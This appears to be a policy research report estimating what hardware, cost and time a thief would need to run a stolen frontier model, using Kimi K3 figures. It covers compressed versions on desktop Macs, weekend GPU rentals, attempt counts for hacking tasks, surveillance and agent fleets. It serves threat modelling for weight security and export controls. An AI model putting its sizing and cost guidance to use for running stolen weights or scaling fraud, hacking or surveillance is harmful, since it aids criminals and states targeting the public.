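Moonshot stores Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each, so the formula gives 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The actual files take up 1.56 TB, partly because the four-bit format also stores a shared scaling number for each block of weights, as Hyperstack explains.

An H200 has 141 gigabytes (GB) of high-bandwidth memory. Eleven hold 1,551 GB, about 9 GB less than the weights take up, so the weights alone need at least twelve. In practice a thief would need sixteen, because H200s usually come in servers of eight and the usual way of dividing a model gives each chip an equal share, which works most easily with a power of two. A user on Moonshot AI's discussion page reported running Kimi K3 on two such servers, with 102.75 GB of weights on each chip.

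Newer chips hold more, but the same rounding applies. Eight B200s have 1,536 GB in total, slightly less than the model's files need, so *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) lists sixteen as the minimum. The announcement comes from the team behind vLLM, a popular open-source program for running models. According to the team, the model barely fits on one server with eight B300s, which have 288 GB each.

The machine also needs working memory for each session. A model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Engineers call this store the KV cache, and in a conventional model it grows with the length of the session:

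*memory per session = tokens so far × layers × numbers stored per token in each layer × bytes per number*

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer. That is about 330 kilobytes per token, so a session of 100,000 tokens takes 33 GB, almost a quarter of an H200's memory.

Kimi K3 needs much less. In 69 of its 93 layers it keeps a summary that stays the same size however long the session gets, and in the other 24 it compresses what it stores. On the two H200 servers, 7.95 GB per chip held about 309,000 tokens across all sessions, enough for three agents with histories of 100,000 tokens each or about eleven with histories of 27,000.

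Quantization reduces the memory requirement more than anything else a thief could do. If Moonshot had stored Kimi K3 at 16 bits per weight, the files would be about 5.6 TB and fill 40 H200s. A thief who finds 16-bit files can compress them, but compression discards information. Moonshot avoided much of the damage by training the model to work at four bits, which would be harder for a thief to do afterwards.

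People have compressed Kimi K3 much further. Unsloth's *kimi k3* recommends a 594 GB version, averaging about 1.7 bits per weight, as a good balance between size and quality. Five H200s could hold it. Moonshot's test scores don't apply to a version this compressed, and small errors probably matter more in a task with hundreds of steps than in a single answer. A stolen frontier model compressed this far may no longer perform at frontier level.

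### Reading and multiplying

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from Epoch AI, gives a formula for the time a chip takes to write one token. In its simplest form, for a model that fits on one chip:

*time per token = the longer of (a) bytes of weights read ÷ memory speed and (b) 2 × weights used × sessions ÷ arithmetic speed*

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts.

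A small model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 16 GB. One H200 reads 4.8 TB a second from memory, so reading all the weights takes 3.3 milliseconds, and the chip must do this for each token it generates. With one session running, the arithmetic for each token is 16 billion operations, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The chip therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory.

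Batching uses the waiting time by having the chip read the weights once for many sessions. In this example, about 200 sessions can share one reading before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. Up to that point, adding a session doesn't slow the others, and doubling the number of sessions nearly halves the cost per token.

Spreading a model over several chips adds a third delay, because the chips have to exchange partial results several times in every layer. Erdil counts four exchanges per layer for a large set-up. Each exchange has a fixed delay, however little data it carries, which Epoch AI puts at 30 microseconds for one common method on a server with eight H100s.

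For Kimi K3 on sixteen H200s, with one session running, the estimate looks like this:

- Reading: the model uses 104 billion weights per token, which take up about 58 GB. Sixteen chips read 77 TB a second between them, so this takes 0.75 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic: 208 billion operations take about 0.01 milliseconds.
- Exchanges: 93 layers × 4 exchanges × 30 microseconds is about 11 milliseconds.

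The total is about 12 milliseconds per token, or roughly 85 tokens a second. The user who ran it measured 16.8 tokens a second. He attributed the shortfall to the H200, which can't calculate directly in Kimi K3's four-bit format and has to convert the weights first. Newer chips don't need this conversion. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on sixteen GB300s.

vLLM raised that to 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small extra model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all at once. The small model has to suit the large one. The startup Inferact trained one for Kimi K3 and published it, but a thief would have to steal one along with the weights or train it.

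### What a mixture of experts changes

Kimi K3 divides most of its weights into 896 groups, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token. It also uses the approximately 55 billion weights outside the experts for every token. A single session therefore reads less than 4% of the model per token.

Batching then saves less, because different sessions need different experts. Erdil's formula for the share of experts that a batch needs, assuming each token picks its experts at random, gives the following for Kimi K3:

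| Sessions in the batch | Share of experts read | Weights read | Weights read per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 104 billion | 104 billion |
| 16 | 25% | 740 billion | 46 billion |
| 56 | 64% | 1,800 billion | 32 billion |
| 200 | 97% | 2,700 billion | 14 billion |

Running 200 sessions at once cuts the reading per session about sevenfold in this design, compared with 200-fold in a conventional model. A thief running one session therefore already gets much of the saving that a conventional model would offer only to someone with many users.

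Reading only part of the model for each token also makes slow memory usable. A server's ordinary memory might deliver 320 GB a second. At that speed, reading all of Kimi K3 for each token would take almost five seconds, but reading only the 58 GB each token needs takes about 0.18 seconds, which allows five or six tokens a second.

### A guess at a larger model

The best closed models may well be larger than Kimi K3. If one has 10 trillion weights, which is a guess, its files would take up about 5.6 TB at four bits per weight, with the same overhead as Kimi K3.

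| Chip | Memory | Fewest to hold Kimi K3 | Used in practice | Fewest to hold 10 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 32 | 70 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | 40 |
| B200 | 192 GB | 9 | 16 | 30 |
| B300 or GB300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 | 20 |

With the same rounding as before, the thief would probably use 64 H200s in eight servers, or 32 B300s in four. Erdil finds that the top speed of a conventional model is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. If that holds here, this model would run at about half the speed of Kimi K3 on similar chips.

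The size guess could be too high or too low, but the number of chips needed grows only in proportion to the size. A thief would need 32 B300s for 10 trillion weights and perhaps 128 for 40 trillion. If the files used eight bits per weight, these numbers would double.

### Four machines compared

The cheapest setup that runs Kimi K3 at a tolerable speed contains no restricted chips. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* describes how Alex Ziskind, who reviews AI hardware, linked four Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. He ran a version of the model compressed to 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per weight, and it generated 14.7 tokens a second. The computers cost about $16,000 each, but Apple has since discontinued them. A commenter on Moonshot AI's discussion page suggested linking sixteen of Nvidia's small DGX Spark computers instead, for a little over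 $100,000.

A server with ordinary memory is cheaper but slower. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* describes a machine that reached that speed running a two-bit version, with 768 GB of ordinary memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The main uncertainty is the price of memory. On another of Moonshot AI's discussion pages, someone who had not yet built such a server estimated that one with 1.5 TB would cost $6,000 to $9,000 secondhand. Other commenters called this impossible and quoted prices that put 1.5 TB of memory alone at $22,000 to $50,000, so 768 GB would cost perhaps $12,000 to $24,000.

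Sellers of H200 servers and GB300 racks mostly quote prices privately, so the table's prices for them are rough estimates. Sixteen chips at the H100's 2022 price of $34,000 each would cost $544,000, not including the servers. At that price, the 72 chips in a GB300 rack would cost $2.4 million, but they are newer and more expensive, so the rack likely costs $3 million or more.

| Machine | Version of Kimi K3 | Rough price | Tokens a second, one session |
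|---|---|---|---|
| Server with ordinary memory and two gaming cards | Two-bit | $20,000 to $30,000 | 4 |
| Four Mac Studios | Compressed to 817 GB | $64,000, discontinued | 14.7 |
| Two H200 servers (16 chips) | Original | $550,000 or more | 16.8 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | Original | $3 million or more | 118 on 16 of the chips, 370 with speculative decoding |

Kimi K3 always thinks before it answers. Thinking for 10,000 tokens takes about 42 minutes on the ordinary server, 11 minutes on the Macs and 10 minutes on the H200s. Sixteen of the rack's chips would take a minute and a half, or about half a minute with speculative decoding.

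Reading the input also takes time. The Macs read about 238 tokens a second, so a 27,000-token file takes them almost two minutes. The ordinary server read 50 to 70 tokens a second and would take about seven and a half minutes. When Ziskind had the Macs build a small web application, they took about four hours, while a cloud service running other models took 15 minutes.

For one session, the H200 servers are barely faster than the Macs and cost more than eight times as much, but they run the full version and can serve many sessions at once. With 54 short requests running together, the two servers generated 147 tokens a second in total, about nine times as many as with one request, while the typical wait for an answer rose only from 28 seconds to 60.

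### How many agents each chip can serve

The gap between old and new chips is much wider when a machine serves many agents. The clearest comparison comes from AgentPerf, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It replays recorded sessions in which AI agents fixed problems in public code. Each session has up to 200 turns, and the average input is about 27,000 tokens. The test adds agents until the machine can no longer run each one at a target speed.

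The first results came out in June 2026 and used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open-weight mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia reported that a GB300 in a full rack served 57.5 agents, about 41 times as many as an H200, which served 1.4.

These figures are probably for a speed of 20 tokens a second per agent, although Nvidia's post gives the speed as 30. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists speeds of 20, 60 and 180, and part of Nvidia's announcement mentions 20 and 60. The 30-token and 20-token versions of the lowest level both allow up to ten seconds before the first token, so the figures almost certainly belong to that level. Three quarters of responses had to reach the required speed.

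Artificial Analysis tested both machines. Nvidia supplied the configuration for the GB300, and Artificial Analysis built the one for the H200. Artificial Analysis warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement because no vendor had tuned its configuration.

In Epoch AI's inference index, which compares chips, the gap between the same two is only about eightfold. That is close to what their hardware suggests, since a GB300 reads memory about 1.7 times as fast as an H200, has twice as much memory and does roughly seven times as many low-precision operations a second. Several features of AgentPerf make its gap larger.

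The minimum speed matters most. Each agent slows down as more share a chip, so a chip that can give a single agent only slightly more than 20 tokens a second reaches that minimum after a few agents, while a faster chip can keep adding them. A chip that gives one agent 19 tokens a second counts as running no agents. The forum user's H200s ran one session of Kimi K3 at 16.8 tokens a second, so they would also have counted as running none. A thief who doesn't mind waiting can set a much lower minimum.

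The rack also connects 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine, so a very large batch can share each expert. Nvidia's engineers had tuned their configuration for the test. The gap narrows to about 24 times per unit of electricity because each GB300 draws more power.

According to its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has since added Kimi K3 to the test and now plots a machine's total output against the speed each agent gets, so the result no longer depends on one cut-off.

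SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, from a research firm that covers the chip industry, shows a 169-fold gap between a GB300 and an H200, but it is weak evidence about what an H200 can do. At 107 tokens a second per user, it lists 11,814 tokens a second for the GB300 and 70 for the H200. The H200 figure stays at 70 at every per-user speed, though, and SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on H200* lists no result at 30 tokens a second or above. The comparison probably repeats one measurement from a single slow session.

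### Running a copy at all

A model about as large as Kimi K3 runs on sixteen H200s or eight B300s, and a compressed version runs on four desktop Macs. In the forum user's test, the H200 servers generated 147 tokens a second, or about 12.7 million a day, which meets this report's threshold for running the model at all. One session on the Macs would generate about 1.3 million a day, a little below that threshold but far more than a person could read, although much of it would be the model's thinking.

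The electricity use would not stand out much either. Nvidia's figures imply about 540 watts per H200 in the AgentPerf test, so sixteen of them would draw under 9 kilowatts, and the servers' other components would add several more. A commercial building can usually supply that.

Kimi K3 is easier to run than a stolen model would be, because its developer wanted people to run it. Before the release, Moonshot worked with the vLLM team, which wrote new code to handle the model's unusual layers. Even so, vLLM had a bug on H200s that used up the memory needed for sessions, and the forum user had to switch to another program, SGLang. A thief would have to write such code without help or steal it from the developer along with the weights. Someone who used to work on the model might manage to write it in days, but a hobbyist could easily fail even with the right hardware.

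The 64 H200s needed for a model of 10 trillion weights would cost about $2.2 million at $34,000 a chip, so hardware alone probably wouldn't keep a ransomware gang with a few million dollars from running even a model that large. A lone person could perhaps afford the Macs.

### Running many copies cheaply

In the AgentPerf results, an H200 serves 1.4 agents, so at $34,000 per chip, each agent needs about $24,000 of chips. If a GB300 rack costs $3 million, each of its 72 chips costs about $42,000 and serves 57.5 agents, or about $730 per agent. One rack could serve about 4,100 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at the lowest speed, which meets the earlier definition of operating at scale. Serving the same number with H200s would take about 3,000 chips and cost roughly $100 million.

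These figures are for one model, one test and one minimum speed. If the true gap were eight times, as in Epoch AI's index, using H200s would be much less impractical, because a thief would need about 580 of them, costing about $20 million. In either case, chips one generation newer make a large operation much cheaper, and the US government restricts them more tightly than the H200.

The rack is also harder to hide. Its chips alone drew about 67 kilowatts in the test, and it needs liquid cooling, so it belongs in a data center. But a thief may not need a whole rack to get most of the benefit. Hyperstack notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more connected chips for serving Kimi K3 efficiently. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, though, B300s handled 6,083 tokens a second per chip, against 8,047 for the GB300 rack, with both giving each user 50 tokens a second. The cost per million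 tokens was 10 cents against 8. (These totals include text that the model reads, so the cost of a million tokens of new writing is much higher.)

An eight-chip B300 server can hold a full copy of Kimi K3. As long as its owner keeps it busy, each of its chips produces about three quarters as much output as a chip in the rack.

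## What a few GPUs, available now and then, are enough for

A small group may get one or two servers for only a few hours at a time. It might share a machine at work, rent one for a weekend, or hijack one and lose it as soon as the owner notices. What the group can do depends on how much the model writes in those hours and whether the work can wait for the next session.

*output = number of GPUs × hours × tokens per GPU per hour*

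Running the model takes a minimum number of GPUs, because the whole model has to fit in memory. For Kimi K3 at its original precision, the minimum is about sixteen H200s. With at least that many, the formula gives the same result whether the hours are continuous or split up, although the difference matters in practice.

### A weekend on sixteen H200s

Sixteen H200s running for 48 hours give 768 GPU-hours. The forum user who ran Kimi K3 on two H200 servers measured 147 tokens a second with 54 short requests running at once, or about 33,000 tokens per GPU-hour. At that rate, a weekend would produce about 25 million tokens, or 19 million words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about five months to read it all, though much of it would be the model's thinking. If the group ran only one session, the weekend would produce 2.9 million tokens.

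Other models generate much more text on the same chips. In vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, eight H200s generated 695 tokens a second with Moonshot's earlier model, which has a trillion weights. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T — H200 vs MI300X* gives 370 tokens a second per H200 for a model with 1.6 trillion weights. Only half of those tokens are output, and the rest are text the model reads. Lambda, a cloud company, got 298 tokens a second from Kimi K3 on sixteen of the newer B200s.

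| Model and chips | Tokens written per second | Tokens written in a weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, one session | 16.8 | 2.9 million |
| Kimi K3 on 16 H200s, 54 short requests | 147 | 25 million |
| Kimi K3 on 16 B200s, 32 requests | 298 | 52 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking on 16 H200s, one copy per server | 1,390 | 240 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on 16 H200s, many sessions | 2,960 | 510 million |

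Kimi K3 generated only about a tenth as much text as Kimi K2 Thinking on the same number of H200s. It uses about three times as many weights per token, which explains only part of the gap. Some of the rest comes from the H200's trouble with Kimi K3's four-bit format, some from splitting one copy of the model across two servers, and the workloads also differed. Software probably accounts for a good part of it, since engineers had much longer to tune the older model. A thief whose stolen model has an unusual design would probably start with output close to the low figures near the top of the table.

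Even 510 million tokens in a weekend is well short of the billions a day that count as running a model at scale.

The high throughput figures also depend on accepting slow replies. In vLLM's test, a request waited almost four minutes on average before the model began to answer, because a thousand requests arrived almost at once. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a set-up where raising each user's speed from about 25 tokens a second to 260 cut the output per GPU from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. A group that can leave a long queue of work overnight gets far more output from its GPU hours than one that wants quick replies.

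### What each restart costs

Before a model can answer anything, someone has to copy its files to the servers and load them into the chips. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) timed this on 32 rented H100s. Setting up the machines took about 8 minutes, copying the files 32 and starting the model 11. With a short check of the files, the total was 52 minutes, which cost $55 at $64 an hour. Hyperstack erases the disks when the customer gives up the machines, so the next session has to repeat these steps.

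*output = number of GPUs × (hours − start-up time × number of sessions) × tokens per GPU per hour*

Setup takes only 2% of an unbroken 48-hour weekend. If the same 48 hours are split into shorter sessions, the group loses 22% of its time with four-hour sessions, 43% with two-hour sessions and 87% with one-hour sessions. The loss is much smaller if the files can stay on the servers between sessions, because the group then mostly just has to start the model.

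Hyperstack's machine was also slow, writing 5.8 tokens a second for one request and 14 in total for four at once. Running four requests all weekend would produce about 2.4 million tokens for $3,072. A single session at 5.8 tokens a second costs about $3 per thousand tokens, roughly eight times the 36 cents it would cost if the same machine ran at 50 tokens a second. The company chose a set-up that was quick and simple to build over one that ran fast, and a more careful engineer could probably do better.

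### Slow machines that run all day

The opposite case is a weak machine that its owner can use at any time. The four linked Mac Studios that ran a compressed Kimi K3 at 14.7 tokens a second would generate 14.7 × 86,400 ≈ 1.27 million tokens a day. They would match the weekend on H200s in twenty days and generate 464 million tokens in a year, as much as eighteen such weekends.

Cheaper machines are even slower. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build* describes a hobbyist who got 3.11 tokens a second from two older gaming cards, ordinary memory and Optane, a slower and cheaper kind of memory that Intel used to make. At that rate, about 270,000 tokens a day, the machine would need three months to match the weekend's output. It also reads only 16.8 tokens a second, so a 27,000-token file takes 27 minutes to read.

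Models somewhat smaller than Kimi K3 suit such hardware better. AppleInsider's *AI calculations on Mac cluster gets a big boost from new RDMA* reports that four Mac Studios ran Kimi K2 Thinking at 28.3 tokens a second, or 2.4 million a day. Meta has since worked with Apple to run its 816-billion-weight Muse Spark Open on two newer Mac Studios. ifun.de's *Apple und Meta machen gemeinsame Sache* reports that Meta showed the model fixing faults in an iPhone app, writing new functions and compiling the result.

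So a lone person with a few desktop computers can generate as much text over a year as a group with occasional access to a server, but the group gets it sooner and from an uncompressed model.

### Which aims survive an interruption

| Aim | What happens when access stops |
|---|---|
| Technical questions, planning | The answer comes later |
| Writing text or making images in bulk | The batch takes longer |
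| Writing code | The code comes later, and an ordinary computer can run it meanwhile |
| Long agent runs | The model has to reread the session, and the agent may lose whatever it had open |
| Phone calls, chats, a break-in under way | The other side hangs up, or has time to react |
| A service with users | The users leave |

The group can resume interrupted work if everything the model needs to continue is text that the group can save. A list of questions meets this condition, so the group can write it during the week, run it on Saturday and read the answers on Sunday.

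It is harder to say whether a few intermittently available GPUs are enough for long agent runs. The coding sessions that Artificial Analysis recorded could grow past 100,000 tokens, and SemiAnalysis' agent test has a median input of 140,000 tokens. In theory, the machine could reuse about 99% of that input from the previous turn, but only while the intermediate results stay in memory. After a shutdown it has to read everything again, which would take about two minutes on sixteen B200s at the reading speed in Lambda's test, about ten minutes on the Macs, and more than two hours on the hobbyist's machine.

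Losing ten minutes once a day matters little. The interruption may do more harm to the agent's work, because by the time the agent resumes, a program it was testing may have stopped or its login to another computer may have expired. The group also can't easily use a different model to fill the gap. Hyperstack reports Moonshot's warning that Kimi K3 can become unstable when it takes over a session that another model began, or when it doesn't get its earlier thinking back.

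Some aims fail even while the group has the servers. A live phone conversation needs a reply within a second or two, which is hard with Kimi K3 because of its thinking. In Hyperstack's test, it wrote 135 tokens for one short answer, 109 of them thinking. At 16.8 tokens a second, that takes about eight seconds.

### Puri's four campaigns

Some crimes may not require a frontier model, in which case having only intermittent access to large servers hardly matters. To test this, Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated in January 2026 how much computing real fraud and disinformation campaigns would have needed if small AI models had done the work. He took the types of threat from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and chose a well-known case for each.

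| Campaign | Historical case | What he simulated | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | The network company Ubiquiti lost over $46 million in 2015 to criminals posing as its employees | 2,500 to 25,000 emails of 100 to 500 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens | 15 to 30 days |
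| Deepfakes | The 2019 app DeepNude, which made fake nude pictures from photographs | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
| Voice cloning | In a 2023 survey, a quarter of US adults had met an AI voice scam or knew someone who had | One spoken reply in a live call | 1 to 2 seconds |

He then broke each campaign into small tasks, such as writing one post or making one picture. He ran language, image and speech models on a V100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, with software that counted the arithmetic and the memory traffic each task used. In simplified form, his formula is:

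*speed the campaign needs = total computing for all its tasks ÷ time allowed*

Nobody knows exactly how long the emails were or how large a model the job would take, so Puri repeated the calculation many times with random values from ranges like those in the table. He let the language models vary from 2 billion to 30 billion weights. He took the middle 95% of the results, then multiplied the upper end by ten to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims or having the model reason before answering. He divided the lower end by ten in case someone found a more efficient method.

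One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra desktop chip could cover most of the estimated range for each campaign, and ten V100s could handle more than the highest estimate for any of them. Ten V100s cost "mere thousands of dollars on eBay", according to Puri. Neither kind of chip was under US export controls at the time of his study.

A rough check by hand gives much the same answer for phishing. The largest campaign in his ranges has 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens, which is about ten tokens a second over 15 days. A model with 30 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 60 GB, so reading all of it for every token at that rate means reading about 580 GB a second. A V100 reads about 900 GB a second. With the tenfold allowance, the campaign needs 5.8 TB a second, and ten V100s can read about 9 TB a second.

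### How far to trust the finding

I trust the estimate of how much computing the campaigns need more than the conclusion that anyone with ten V100s could run them. Puri grants that nobody has fully proved that models this small can do the job, but he cites experiments on parts of it. Open models with as few as 7 billion weights changed people's political views more than a human control group did, and people recognized fake faces and fake voices only about 60% of the time. In another study he cites, Claude 3.5 wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those of human experts. Claude 3.5 is not a small model, but Puri includes it because several small open models have since overtaken it in a public ranking.

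An operation that matches the size of a past campaign won't necessarily match its effect. The historical cases mostly worked without AI, for reasons that have little to do with writing. In the Ubiquiti simulation, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls employees' email accounts, which was probably the hard part. It is also uncertain whether the Brexit accounts changed many votes.

The voice-cloning estimate covers less than the survey figure beside it might suggest, because Puri simulated only one reply in one call. The quarter of American adults who encountered these scams were reached by many callers, not by one with ten V100s. Ten V100s could probably run a few such conversations at once, but thousands of simultaneous calls would need far more hardware.

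A smaller problem is that Puri describes the deepfake campaign as lasting about a month in one place and 50 to 100 days in another. A month would raise the speed it needs by two or three times, which his tenfold allowance covers. He also argues that a limit low enough to stop the criminals would stop much legitimate work, reporting that every ordinary use of AI he compared needed more computing than any of the campaigns. His own figures don't always support this. He lists 10 to 100 trillion operations for a day of transcribing calls at a 20-person call center, while a botnet that writes 10 million tokens with a 7-billion-weight model needs about 140,000 trillion, by the usual rule of two operations per weight per token. The comparison holds up better for his scientific example, predicting the shapes of 559 proteins, which he puts at 100,000 trillion to a million trillion operations.

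Puri accepts that limits on computing help against threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. But he argues that damage often doesn't depend on scale. The Brexit campaign was small, and he thinks someone using AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing.

His study bears indirectly on stolen frontier models. If he is right, stolen weights would help a thief little with these four crimes, because small models that anyone can download already do the work. A frontier model could do the writing too. If Kimi K3 uses four thinking tokens for every token it puts in an email, the largest phishing campaign takes about 62 million tokens, or two and a half weekends on sixteen H200s, which fill two expensive servers. Ten second-hand chips running a small model can do the same job, though the frontier model might write somewhat better emails.

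### How many attempts a weekend buys

A stolen frontier model matters more for tasks that small models can't do. AI companies and government testers such as the UK AI Security Institute give frontier models difficult hacking and biology tasks and record how often the models succeed. Estimating how much hardware such a task requires takes both the success rate and the number of tokens per attempt.

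*attempts = tokens available ÷ tokens per attempt*

*chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate)^attempts*

The success rates and token counts below are invented. The 25 million tokens are the weekend on sixteen H200s.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts in a weekend | Chance of a success if 1% of attempts work | If 10% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 254 | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 million | 25 | 22% | 93% |
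| 10 million | 2 | 2% | 19% |
| 100 million | 0 | none | none |

If each attempt takes a million tokens, a thief with two servers for a weekend would probably succeed at least once with a model that works only one time in ten, even though such a model looks unreliable in a test report. At 100 million tokens per attempt, the same thief would need four weekends for a single attempt, and an interruption could ruin it.

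The second formula assumes that attempts are independent, which they aren't. Some tasks are beyond a model, and it will fail on all 254 attempts. The formula also suits only tasks where a failure does no harm to the thief and a success is easy to recognize. Looking for a flaw in a program on one's own computer meets both conditions. Attacking a company's network fails the first, because the first failed attempt may alert its defenders, and laboratory advice fails the second, because it is hard to check. The group would also run out of human time long before it ran out of tokens. A thousand questions at 10,000 tokens each would use less than half the weekend, but somebody has to understand the answers and act on them.

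Money is a smaller obstacle than access. SemiAnalysis' figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that an H200 costs its owner about $1.22 an hour, though a customer would pay more. At the owner's cost, 768 GPU-hours come to about $940, or $37 per million tokens for Kimi K3 at the forum user's speed. 25 attempts of a million tokens each would cost less than $1,000. If the model succeeds a tenth of the time, the average cost per success is about $370.

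The same attempt can cost very different amounts on different machines. The Macs took about four hours to build a web application, so they can have written at most 212,000 tokens. Writing that many in a single session on Hyperstack's 32 H100s would take ten hours and cost about $650, compared with about 40 cents on a busy H200 server running DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent also reads a great deal, which would raise the cost in both cases. A company's commercial prices are therefore a poor guide to what a thief with an almost idle machine would pay for a harmful task.

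### Hosting a model or buying access

Anyone can already download Kimi K3 and run it without supervision. Whether criminals do this or prefer accounts on commercial services is some evidence of how much a stolen model would change.

Rogue actors both run their own models and misuse models hosted by companies. People downloaded the DeepNude app, a variant of a small image model, 95,000 times in its first week, and copies still circulate. The groups that Google's analysts found on hijacked servers were also hosting their own models. Other criminals trade in stolen accounts, and OpenAI has closed accounts that government-linked hackers were using for cyberattacks.

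It is hard to judge from public cases which of the two is more common. Puri notes that the specific models behind real attacks are rarely disclosed. An AI company can see how customers use its model and announce that it has banned some of them, while outsiders can't see what happens on a private machine. Public cases therefore probably overstate the share of criminals who buy access.

Most of them will probably buy it anyway. By Puri's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 costs about $8 per million output tokens, roughly a fifth of the per-token cost of the weekend on H200s, and it requires no setup. MindStudio estimates that a subscription to a cloud service offering Kimi K3 and many other models would take centuries to cost as much as the four Macs.

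If criminals could host a strong model now but seldom do, a lack of chips isn't what stops them. They may lack the skill, or commercial accounts may serve them well enough. Stricter chip controls would make little difference to these criminals, and a stolen frontier model might not either, at least until it was clearly better than what they could already download. Stricter account checks could push some of them toward hosting, and the price of chips would then begin to matter to them.

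However, we can't infer much about the most dangerous users from the habits of ordinary criminals. A fraudster can often word a request so that a commercial model helps, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon has much more reason to expect a refusal, a ban and a report to the authorities. They therefore have the strongest motive to run a private copy, and they need it for only a few questions at a time.

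## What takes thousands of GPUs

Someone who wants answers to a few hundred questions needs a couple of servers for a weekend. Other aims need more hardware because the harm grows with the number of agents running or people reached. A thief might want to speed up its own AI research, watch or persuade a whole population, run a very large force of hacking agents, or sell the model's output to the public. These are mostly government aims, and a government may already own data centers. Chip scarcity would limit a government only if an aim takes more chips than it can get.

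### How many agents one chip runs

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of a longer Epoch AI report, estimates how many agents the world's AI chips could run at once. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many chips the industry can make. They calculated how many GB300s or equivalent chips the memory could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run. The estimate is 33 to 171 million agents with today's most capable models and about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent. An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, so 33 million of them would work as many hours as about 140 million full-time employees.

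In Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf test, a GB300 served 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li and Bye used that figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. The same chips would run 33 to 171 million frontier agents, or between one and about five per chip.

*GPUs needed = agents wanted ÷ agents per GPU*

| Agents | GB300s, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300s, frontier model | H200s, frontier model | Price of the GB300s for a frontier model |
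|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 190 to 1,000 | 1,500 to 8,000 | $8 million to $40 million |
| 100,000 | 1,700 | 19,000 to 100,000 | 150,000 to 800,000 | $800 million to $4 billion |
| 1 million | 17,000 | 190,000 to 1 million | 1.5 million to 8 million | $8 billion to $40 billion |

The H200 column assumes that a GB300 does the work of eight H200s, as in Epoch AI's inference index. With AgentPerf's 41-fold gap, the H200 numbers would be five times higher. The prices use the roughly $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for a B300, the version of the chip sold in ordinary servers, and leave out buildings and electricity. At the top of the range, a million agents would take two thirds of all the GB300s in existence at the end of 2025, when there were about 1.5 million according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*

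The weakest part of the estimate is the frontier model itself, because developers don't publish how large their models are or how many sessions a chip serves. That probably explains the fivefold range. Real chips may also perform worse than calculated. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), GB300s running Kimi K3 reached only about half the throughput that Epoch AI's index predicts. But a thief who tolerates slow agents can fit more of them on each chip.

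### Speeding up AI research

Banerjee's example of a model worth stealing is an unreleased one from OpenAI that makes AI research five times faster. A country that is behind in AI could steal it, run it internally and speed up its own research just as much. Banerjee adds that without such a speed-up, an unreleased model may not be worth much more than a released one.

Research takes a lot of computing power because an AI lab tries many ideas and most of them fail. Running the AI agents that do the research takes less computing power than running the experiments they design. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, projects that once AI did most of a leading company's research, the company would use 5 to 10% of its computing power to run the agents, 35% for experiments and 20% to generate training data.

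A thief that copied that division, with 6% for the agents, would need nearly six chips for experiments for every chip that runs agents. A fleet of 100,000 frontier agents on 19,000 to 100,000 GB300s would therefore need another 110,000 to 580,000 chips. The thief could run fewer experiments, but its agents would spend more of their time waiting for results and the speed-up would shrink. Chip scarcity hampers this aim more than the other three. This aim is also a race, so the thief's chip count matters relative to that of the company it stole from.

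### Watching or persuading a population

Mass surveillance takes thousands of GPUs because there are so many messages to read. In a country of 100 million people who each write or receive 5,000 tokens a day, the total is 500 billion tokens a day. Kimi K3 does about 208 billion operations per token, so reading everything once would take roughly 10^23 operations a day. That would require 1,200 H100s running at full speed, or several thousand in practice.

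A government would do better to screen the messages with a small model first, though. A model with 8 billion weights needs a thirteenth of the arithmetic, so about 90 H100s at full speed could process the same messages and pass the few suspicious ones to a better model. Anyone can download a model that small. A stolen frontier model would improve the review of the suspicious messages, which takes far fewer chips.

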